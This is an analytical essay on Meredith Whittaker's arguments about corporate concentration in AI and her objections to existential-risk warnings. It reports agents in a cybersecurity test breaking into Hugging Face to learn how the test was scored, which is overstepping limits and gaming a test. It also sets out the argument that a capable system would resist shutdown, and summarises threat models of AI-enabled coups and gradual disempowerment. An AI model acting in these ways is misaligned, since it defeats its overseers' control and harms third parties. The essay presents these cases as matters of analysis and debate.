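In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on its own code, which the models had not seen. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen seven times faster since then, by about 0.156 a year.

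The curve doesn't show whether compute or methods caused this. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposes that both contributed. Two years of research came together in a single model around March 2026, in this account, and OpenAI then caught up on compute it had not been using. Predicting text is also only part of a model's ability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards success at tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which rely on such training. METR's researchers have since noted that two broad capability indexes show no such break in 2026, according to Techkoll's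 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Methods still matter a great deal, but fewer of them are public. Google published the transformer for anyone to copy. Pachocki (2026) explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that OpenAI hesitated even to publish its curve because it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that AI companies rarely share such data. A method that one company keeps to itself concentrates power much as a private data centre does, though usually for less time. OpenAI kept the training of its first reasoning model secret in September 2024, but DeepSeek published a working recipe four months later.

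### Who owns the compute

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025 and were on course to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market, according to *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, a piece by anti-monopoly campaigners. That share covers ordinary web hosting as well as AI, but few other companies can afford data centres on this scale, so the claim that AI depends on a few firms for computing power looks strong.

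Whittaker's thesis is harder to apply to the companies that train the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic have been at or near the front of the field for years, and neither began as an advertising platform. In a 2025 response to Whittaker's essay, Akshay Shah argues that they and the French company Mistral found the money, chips and staff they needed without decades of private data. To Shah, the boom looks more like any rush into an expensive new technology than a trick by old monopolists.

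Whittaker argues that companies such as OpenAI depend on Big Tech. After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, she and two AI Now colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, cited the affair as proof in *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*. Microsoft had backed Altman, offered jobs to any staff who wanted to leave, and gained a non-voting seat on the board. It also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's models. "There is no AI without Big Tech," the three wrote, in a passage quoted in The Nation's *Silicon Landlords*. Their reason was that nearly every start-up trains its systems on computers belonging to Microsoft, Amazon or Google and needs those companies to reach customers.

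### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are still dependents

Much of this has changed. Microsoft gave up the board seat in 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft kept about 27% of the company but lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and also signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. ChatGPT reaches hundreds of millions of people without relying on another company's search engine or office software.

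Anthropic has spread its dependence even more widely, across three competing cloud providers, which puts it in a better position than a company with only one. Amazon had invested $8 billion in it by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% in early 2025, without voting rights. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion between them, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

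Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could cover its costs from revenue. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, and Anthropic's was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026. Those sums are huge for young companies but small compared with the cost of the compute they have promised to buy, so both have relied on investors, several of whom are also their suppliers. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* describes how large companies use venture funding and cloud services to steer start-ups that they don't own. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that the large companies have arranged the market so that they profit whichever start-up succeeds.

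But the suppliers have become dependent too. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of signed business. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would have to replace a very large amount of business. Tan and Thelen (2026), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, offer a better description than Whittaker's. They see the cloud business as a "choke point" for the whole economy, but one that relies on collaboration with partner firms, whereas the older platforms dominated their partners.

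Whittaker's "dependents" is therefore right if it means that OpenAI and Anthropic can't operate without a few suppliers, but misleading if it suggests that they do what those suppliers want. Control of AI is about as concentrated as Whittaker says, but a shrinking share of the money behind it comes from surveillance. Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle don't make most of their money from advertising, and SoftBank, another of OpenAI's largest backers, is an investment company.

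### What a downloadable model gives away

Whittaker doubts that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, offer an escape from control by a few firms. In a 2024 paper in *Nature* with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West, she argued that companies use "open" loosely and gain from doing so. A developer who downloads Meta's Llama, for example, gets the finished model but not the training data, the labour of the people who prepared that data, the compute to train a successor, or a way to reach customers. Outsiders who improve the model also do unpaid work that its maker can use in its products. Whittaker made the same case in her 2026 conversation for AI Now.

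All of this still holds, but Chinese companies have made the finished model much more valuable. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell it. The company put the cost of the main training run for the underlying model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and the price of the chips. Alibaba's Qwen models became popular with American companies. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. The best Chinese open-weight models have since stayed within months of the leading American models.

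Open-weight models have shifted real power to customers, who can now threaten to leave OpenAI. A hospital or law firm can run a capable model on its own machines, where no AI company sees the queries. But the largest open-weight models need a server full of expensive chips, and many users will rent one from Amazon or Microsoft. That leaves control of computing infrastructure, Whittaker's main worry, with the same large companies. The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies like Alibaba continuing to give them away, and Alibaba is itself a giant platform that sells advertising and cloud services.

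### Evidence that industry has captured research

Companies dominate the development of large models. In 2022 they produced 32 significant machine-learning models and universities produced three, ITPro Today reported. It added that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 graphics chips for all its work, while Meta was aiming for 350,000. Industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), and about 70% of people with new AI doctorates now go into industry, up from 20% two decades ago. Companies are less dominant in published research. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

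These numbers show dependence, but capture also requires that the dependence change what researchers study or say. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, points to internal Google documents that Reuters obtained. Google had begun to require its researchers to consult policy and public relations teams before they wrote on certain topics, and a manager told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. The manager added that this did not mean hiding the real challenges. This is good evidence of pressure on Google's own staff, but weaker evidence of pressure on professors with Google grants, who don't have managers at Google.

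There is also evidence that firms have not fully captured AI research. Mateos-Garcia, writing for the OECD, shares the concern about corporate influence but notes that many of the ideas behind recent advances came from universities and public laboratories. Gebru's paper appeared and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Working at a university, Gundlach and colleagues tested a central belief about AI progress with models small enough to be cheap.

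Their study also shows the limit, since they had to extrapolate to the scale that matters most. Similarly, METR could analyse OpenAI's acceleration only because OpenAI chose to publish the figures, and it still lacks the data to explain them. "Capture" may be too strong a word for a field with so many vocal critics, but companies do decide which facts about the largest models those critics can see.

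### Smaller models, public machines and organised workers

Whittaker proposes smaller models built on purpose-made data and public infrastructure. The nearest existing example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They trained it on a public machine, published its weights and the means to reconstruct its training data, and left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling. But most of the data still came from the public web, and the machine runs on Nvidia's chips. Apertus shows that a public body can build a usable model and account for what went into it, which is most of what Whittaker asks for. It was well behind the best commercial models when it appeared, though, so it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants the public to own the most capable AI.

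None of this stops the companies from carrying on as before, and Whittaker looks to their employees to stop them. "There's a lot of power in being able to withhold your labor collectively," she told Fast Company, as quoted in *Lessons from Meredith Whittaker*. Her best evidence is the Project Maven protest, after which Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, but Google dropped that pledge in February 2025.

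AI researchers should have more leverage than most workers, since Meta reportedly offered one of them $250 million over four years. But people with such offers have little need for a union, and the companies are trying to automate the work. Lorica names the share of model development done by AI as one of two things to watch in 2027, and a strike would disrupt the companies less as that share grows.

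## Whittaker's objections to warnings of existential risk

The warnings about AI that drew the most attention in the spring of 2023 concerned existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They had little to do with surveillance or corporate power. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to build AlexNet, announced that he had left Google. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, his reasons included his age and a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

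In a 22-word statement later that month, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance" (Fortune, 2023), but he signed the new statement, which did not include a call for a pause. Hinton and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

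Whittaker responded in a run of interviews and speeches. She made five separate arguments, some much better than others.

### Consciousness and the off switch

In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, an interviewer asked Whittaker whether people should worry that AI would "come to life" and wipe out humanity. She replied that she saw no evidence that large models "have the spark of consciousness", and added that "we can still unplug the servers".

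The case for existential risk doesn't depend on consciousness, although the question invited an answer about it. The case rests on capability and goals. Suppose a system plans, persuades and writes software better than any person, and training has left it with a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. Whatever the goal is, the system will probably get further with it by staying switched on and acquiring money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown whether or not it feels anything, just as a chess program defends its king without feeling fear. A critic can deny that training produces such goals, or that any system will become so capable, but the absence of consciousness doesn't support either objection.

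Whittaker did address capability in a speech in Berlin that June, saying there was no evidence that AI was close to "malevolent superintelligence" or ever would be, according to *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023). Later results in mathematics have undermined the part of this claim about superintelligence. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In June 2026 Whittaker was still describing a chatbot as a system "averaging what's already out there", according to The Next Web, but it is hard to describe a proof that nobody had found in 167 years as an average. However, a system can prove theorems without having any goal beyond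 the problem in front of it, so these results, though strong evidence of capability, are almost no evidence of malevolence.

The best recent evidence about AI agents' goals comes from a break-in in July 2026, which METR reported in August. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Agents can evidently do serious unauthorised things for a mundane reason, without malice. The break-in is not evidence that they wanted power for its own sake or that people had lost the ability to stop them.

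Unplugging the servers works if someone notices the trouble in time, has the authority to act and can tolerate the disruption. Whittaker's thesis implies that the disruption will grow, since she thinks a few companies are becoming the infrastructure on which other institutions run. In her conversation for AI Now Institute, she mentions the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled millions of computers and grounded flights. A hospital that relied on AI for its daily work could not switch it off for an afternoon without harming patients. Concentration also helps in one way, because a government could shut a few huge data centres far more easily than it could recall an open-weight model from thousands of private machines.

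Whittaker has not changed her mind. Mohan reports that in a BBC interview in October 2026, she said the risk was real but fears of AI turning on humanity had no scientific basis. She cited a CNN report that a chatbot used by American intelligence had invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and that the US had prepared a military response. She argued that nobody could call such a system superintelligent. That is fair, but a system doesn't have to be superintelligent to start a war. If the report is right, her example supports her warning about careless use, but it also shows one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

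### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Whittaker told Fast Company that talk of doom was distracting people from "what's real on the ground and much harder to solve". She made the same complaint to Context, which pointed to the abuse of Kenyan workers who label data, the environmental cost of computing and AI-generated propaganda. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made a similar argument. Lennard (2026) also made it in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, naming data centres and AI weapons as the neglected subjects.

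The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this causal claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the items would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated various outcomes.

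The news about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right, the news should also have lowered their ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
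|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

Only the first figure, a rise, was clearly statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42, the only result that favours Whittaker, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and disappeared when they repeated the measurement with more people. In all groups, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

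So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias. But the participants saw five items once, and they could raise one rating without lowering another. A minister with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

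The record on policy is mixed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, restricts facial recognition by police, and puts safety duties on the makers of the most powerful models, so a single law can deal with both kinds of harm. Britain's record gives Whittaker's objection more support. The government held a summit on the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed this the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. By then the government was thinking mainly of crime and national security, so fear of extinction was at most part of the cause. Still, a public body with scarce expertise set aside one of Whittaker's concerns in favour of "serious" risks.

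People who fear extinction may in any case have practical reasons to talk about the present. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns. Concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

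Whittaker also suspects that the warnings are good for business because they make AI seem powerful enough to be worth investing in. She mocked the extinction statement as technology leaders overpromising their product, according to a summary by AI Now Institute. At the Futurist Summit, she called ChatGPT "a very expensive advertisement" and said that venture capital depends on hype to earn a return, according to the *Transcript*.

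Timing alone can't establish this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success caused investment and alarm to rise together.

The other half of the suspicion concerns regulation. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license companies to develop powerful AI. OpenAI could afford licensing more easily than a start-up could. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* points out that he soon threatened to withdraw from the European Union if it "overregulated" AI. As the article reads Whittaker, he may have preferred rules about distant dangers because Congress was unlikely to pass them soon. The worry extends beyond the left. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built as fast as possible, warned of a "cartel of government-blessed A.I.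 vendors".

The companies' later actions seem inconsistent with wanting strict safety rules to keep out rivals. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required safety plans from developers who spent over $100 million on training a model. The bill would have burdened the leading companies while sparing most start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after winning amendments, and the governor vetoed it. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead.

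Anthropic has generally been friendlier to safety laws, but in October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would have needed no licence. The Next Web reported that the draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

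This looks like an ordinary industry trying to keep its regulation light. It supports Whittaker's doubt that the executives' calls for regulation were sincere, and counts against the idea that they want heavy regulation to keep out competitors. Digital Watch's *Town Hall*, a summary of a panel on which Whittaker spoke, says that investment and lobbying have reduced discussion of AI safety. Companies would be unlikely to lobby against such discussion if they profited from it.

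The American arrangement for testing models before release is harder to classify. An executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare argued in October that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. The forced withdrawal did not help Anthropic. But the administration has refused to release information about the framework, and secret rules tend to help companies with good access to officials, which start-ups seldom have.

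None of this settles whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A company can profit from a true statement, and people can be sincere about a danger while making money from it. Hogg (2023) quotes Hinton as saying, in reply to the charge that the warnings were a corporate plot, "I left Google so that I could speak freely". In a *Statement* (2026) from Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance, its director, Evan Greer, says that nobody can really trust what "these self-interested billionaires" say, but that people should believe the technology is dangerous.

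Whittaker's own warnings deserve the same scrutiny for self-interest. She runs the secure messaging app Signal, and in an interview with Fortune (2025) she called AI agents an "existential threat" to such apps. Alarm about agents is good publicity for Signal. Her technical point about what an agent can read on a phone is still correct, and anyone can check it without considering her motives.

### Why the signatories don't simply stop

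Whittaker objected that the signatories of the extinction statement included some of the few people able to do what it asked. She told Fast Company that people would know the statement "isn't just theater" when they left their jobs and shut down the data centres. She compared the signatories to an American president publishing a plea for someone to issue an executive order.

The usual answer is competition. If two companies would both rather pause together than race each other, but each would do best by racing while the other paused, each will race whatever it expects the other to do. Both then get a result they like less than a joint pause. An executive in this position can honestly ask for a law while refusing to stop alone. Whittaker's president, by contrast, could bind everyone in the government by signing the order.

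The answer is less convincing for 2023 than it sounds. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, and few other companies then had models nearly as advanced. Competition law would have made a private agreement awkward, but each company could have publicly offered to stop if the others did. In September 2026 the heads of major AI companies did call for a "pause", according to Fight for the Future. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* describes industry insiders also demanding enforceable treaties and a global licensing regime. Someone caught in a race would ask for such measures, but the companies kept releasing models that autumn.

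Some employees have met Whittaker's test. *Ex-Anthropic And OpenAI Researcher Warns That AI Could 'Kill Us All'* (Gowdy, 2026) reports a warning from a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported in November 2026 that many current employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some thought training should stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Staff who say this about unreleased products are probably not doing it as marketing, so "theater" is the wrong word for these employees, though it may still fit executives who share the worry and carry on.

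OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October supports a different part of Whittaker's argument. The company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. The three dispute this, and Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but the three wrote that they feared a chilling effect on open disagreement about safety. Whittaker said in 2023 that raising concerns works only if the people who raise them are safe. She was thinking of Google's critics, but her point now applies equally to people who worry about extinction.

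### Whose existence counts

Whittaker was angry with Hinton for a more personal reason. She said she had not seen him support the employees who organised at Google, or Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its AI ethics team, when the company forced them out. She called his interviews a "redemption tour". Hinton told CNN that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker found the second remark "stunning". She said that AI already harms Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers, and that those harms are existential for them.

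The dispute is partly about the word "existential". Hinton meant a threat to the existence of humanity, while Whittaker means a threat to the existence or livelihood of particular people. Both meanings are legitimate. A man whom the police wrongly jail after a false face match may lose his job and home. That harm is serious, but calling it existential doesn't make it as great as the end of the human race. Hinton's remark is true in his own sense of the word.

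Whittaker and people who warn of extinction do disagree about priorities. She told *Slate*, in an interview that Belshaw excerpts, that the focus on existential threats implies waiting until "the most privileged person in the entire world" is in danger. Someone worried about extinction can reply that it would kill the marginalised along with everyone else. They might also cite a survey of machine-learning researchers, mentioned by Hoes and Gilardi, whose median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome such as extinction. Five per cent of eight billion lives is 400 million, more than any present harm from AI. But the 5% is a guess, and by this reasoning a large enough imagined disaster would justify neglecting almost anything, whereas people can measure present harms and know roughly how to reduce them. Reasonable people will weigh these considerations differently, but none of their conclusions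 requires waiting until the most privileged are in danger.

Whittaker's strongest point is about whose warnings get attention. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study was careful evidence of a fault in products already on sale, but world leaders never gave it the kind of reception they gave Hinton's forecasts. That difference is a reason to listen to Gebru sooner, though it has no bearing on whether Hinton is right.

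### Concentrated power as a catastrophic risk

The two sides have more in common than they did in 2023, because some researchers who study catastrophic risk now worry about the concentration of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three AI risks that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and the centralisation of power came second, chosen by 23.5%. 21.6% of the experts chose dangerous capabilities in AI systems.

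In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues describe how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI systems that replaced them could be trained to be loyal to one leader, openly or secretly. A company or government that kept the most capable models for itself would also have an advantage that no one else could match. Whittaker relies on workers' refusal as a check, as when Google's workers opposed Project Maven. If the paper is right, AI would remove that check. The paper's argument about exclusive access also casts doubt on keeping the strongest models for internal use only, which is one response to the fears that Axios reported.

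*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without a coup. States and companies have looked after people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and consent, the paper argues, and that need shrinks as AI takes over the work. Replacing a clerk with cheaper AI or an analyst with faster AI can look sensible each time, even as people lose the means to make institutions serve them. Whittaker expressed a similar fear when she told Context in 2023 that society was "ceding more and more decision making power" to a small group of companies. However, she expects the owners of those companies to stay in charge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think competition could eventually strip even the owners of control.

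Carlini has asked people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about existential risk to stop fighting each other, arguing that existential catastrophe is mostly "one step further" along from what the first group already fears. Whittaker has shown little interest in a truce. Early in 2026 she described half the technology industry as "praying to a sky god that lives on an Nvidia chip". The two camps' remedies also conflict. Letting only a few closely supervised companies train the most powerful models might make it harder for terrorists to get them, but easier for those companies, or the government supervising them, to dominate everyone else.
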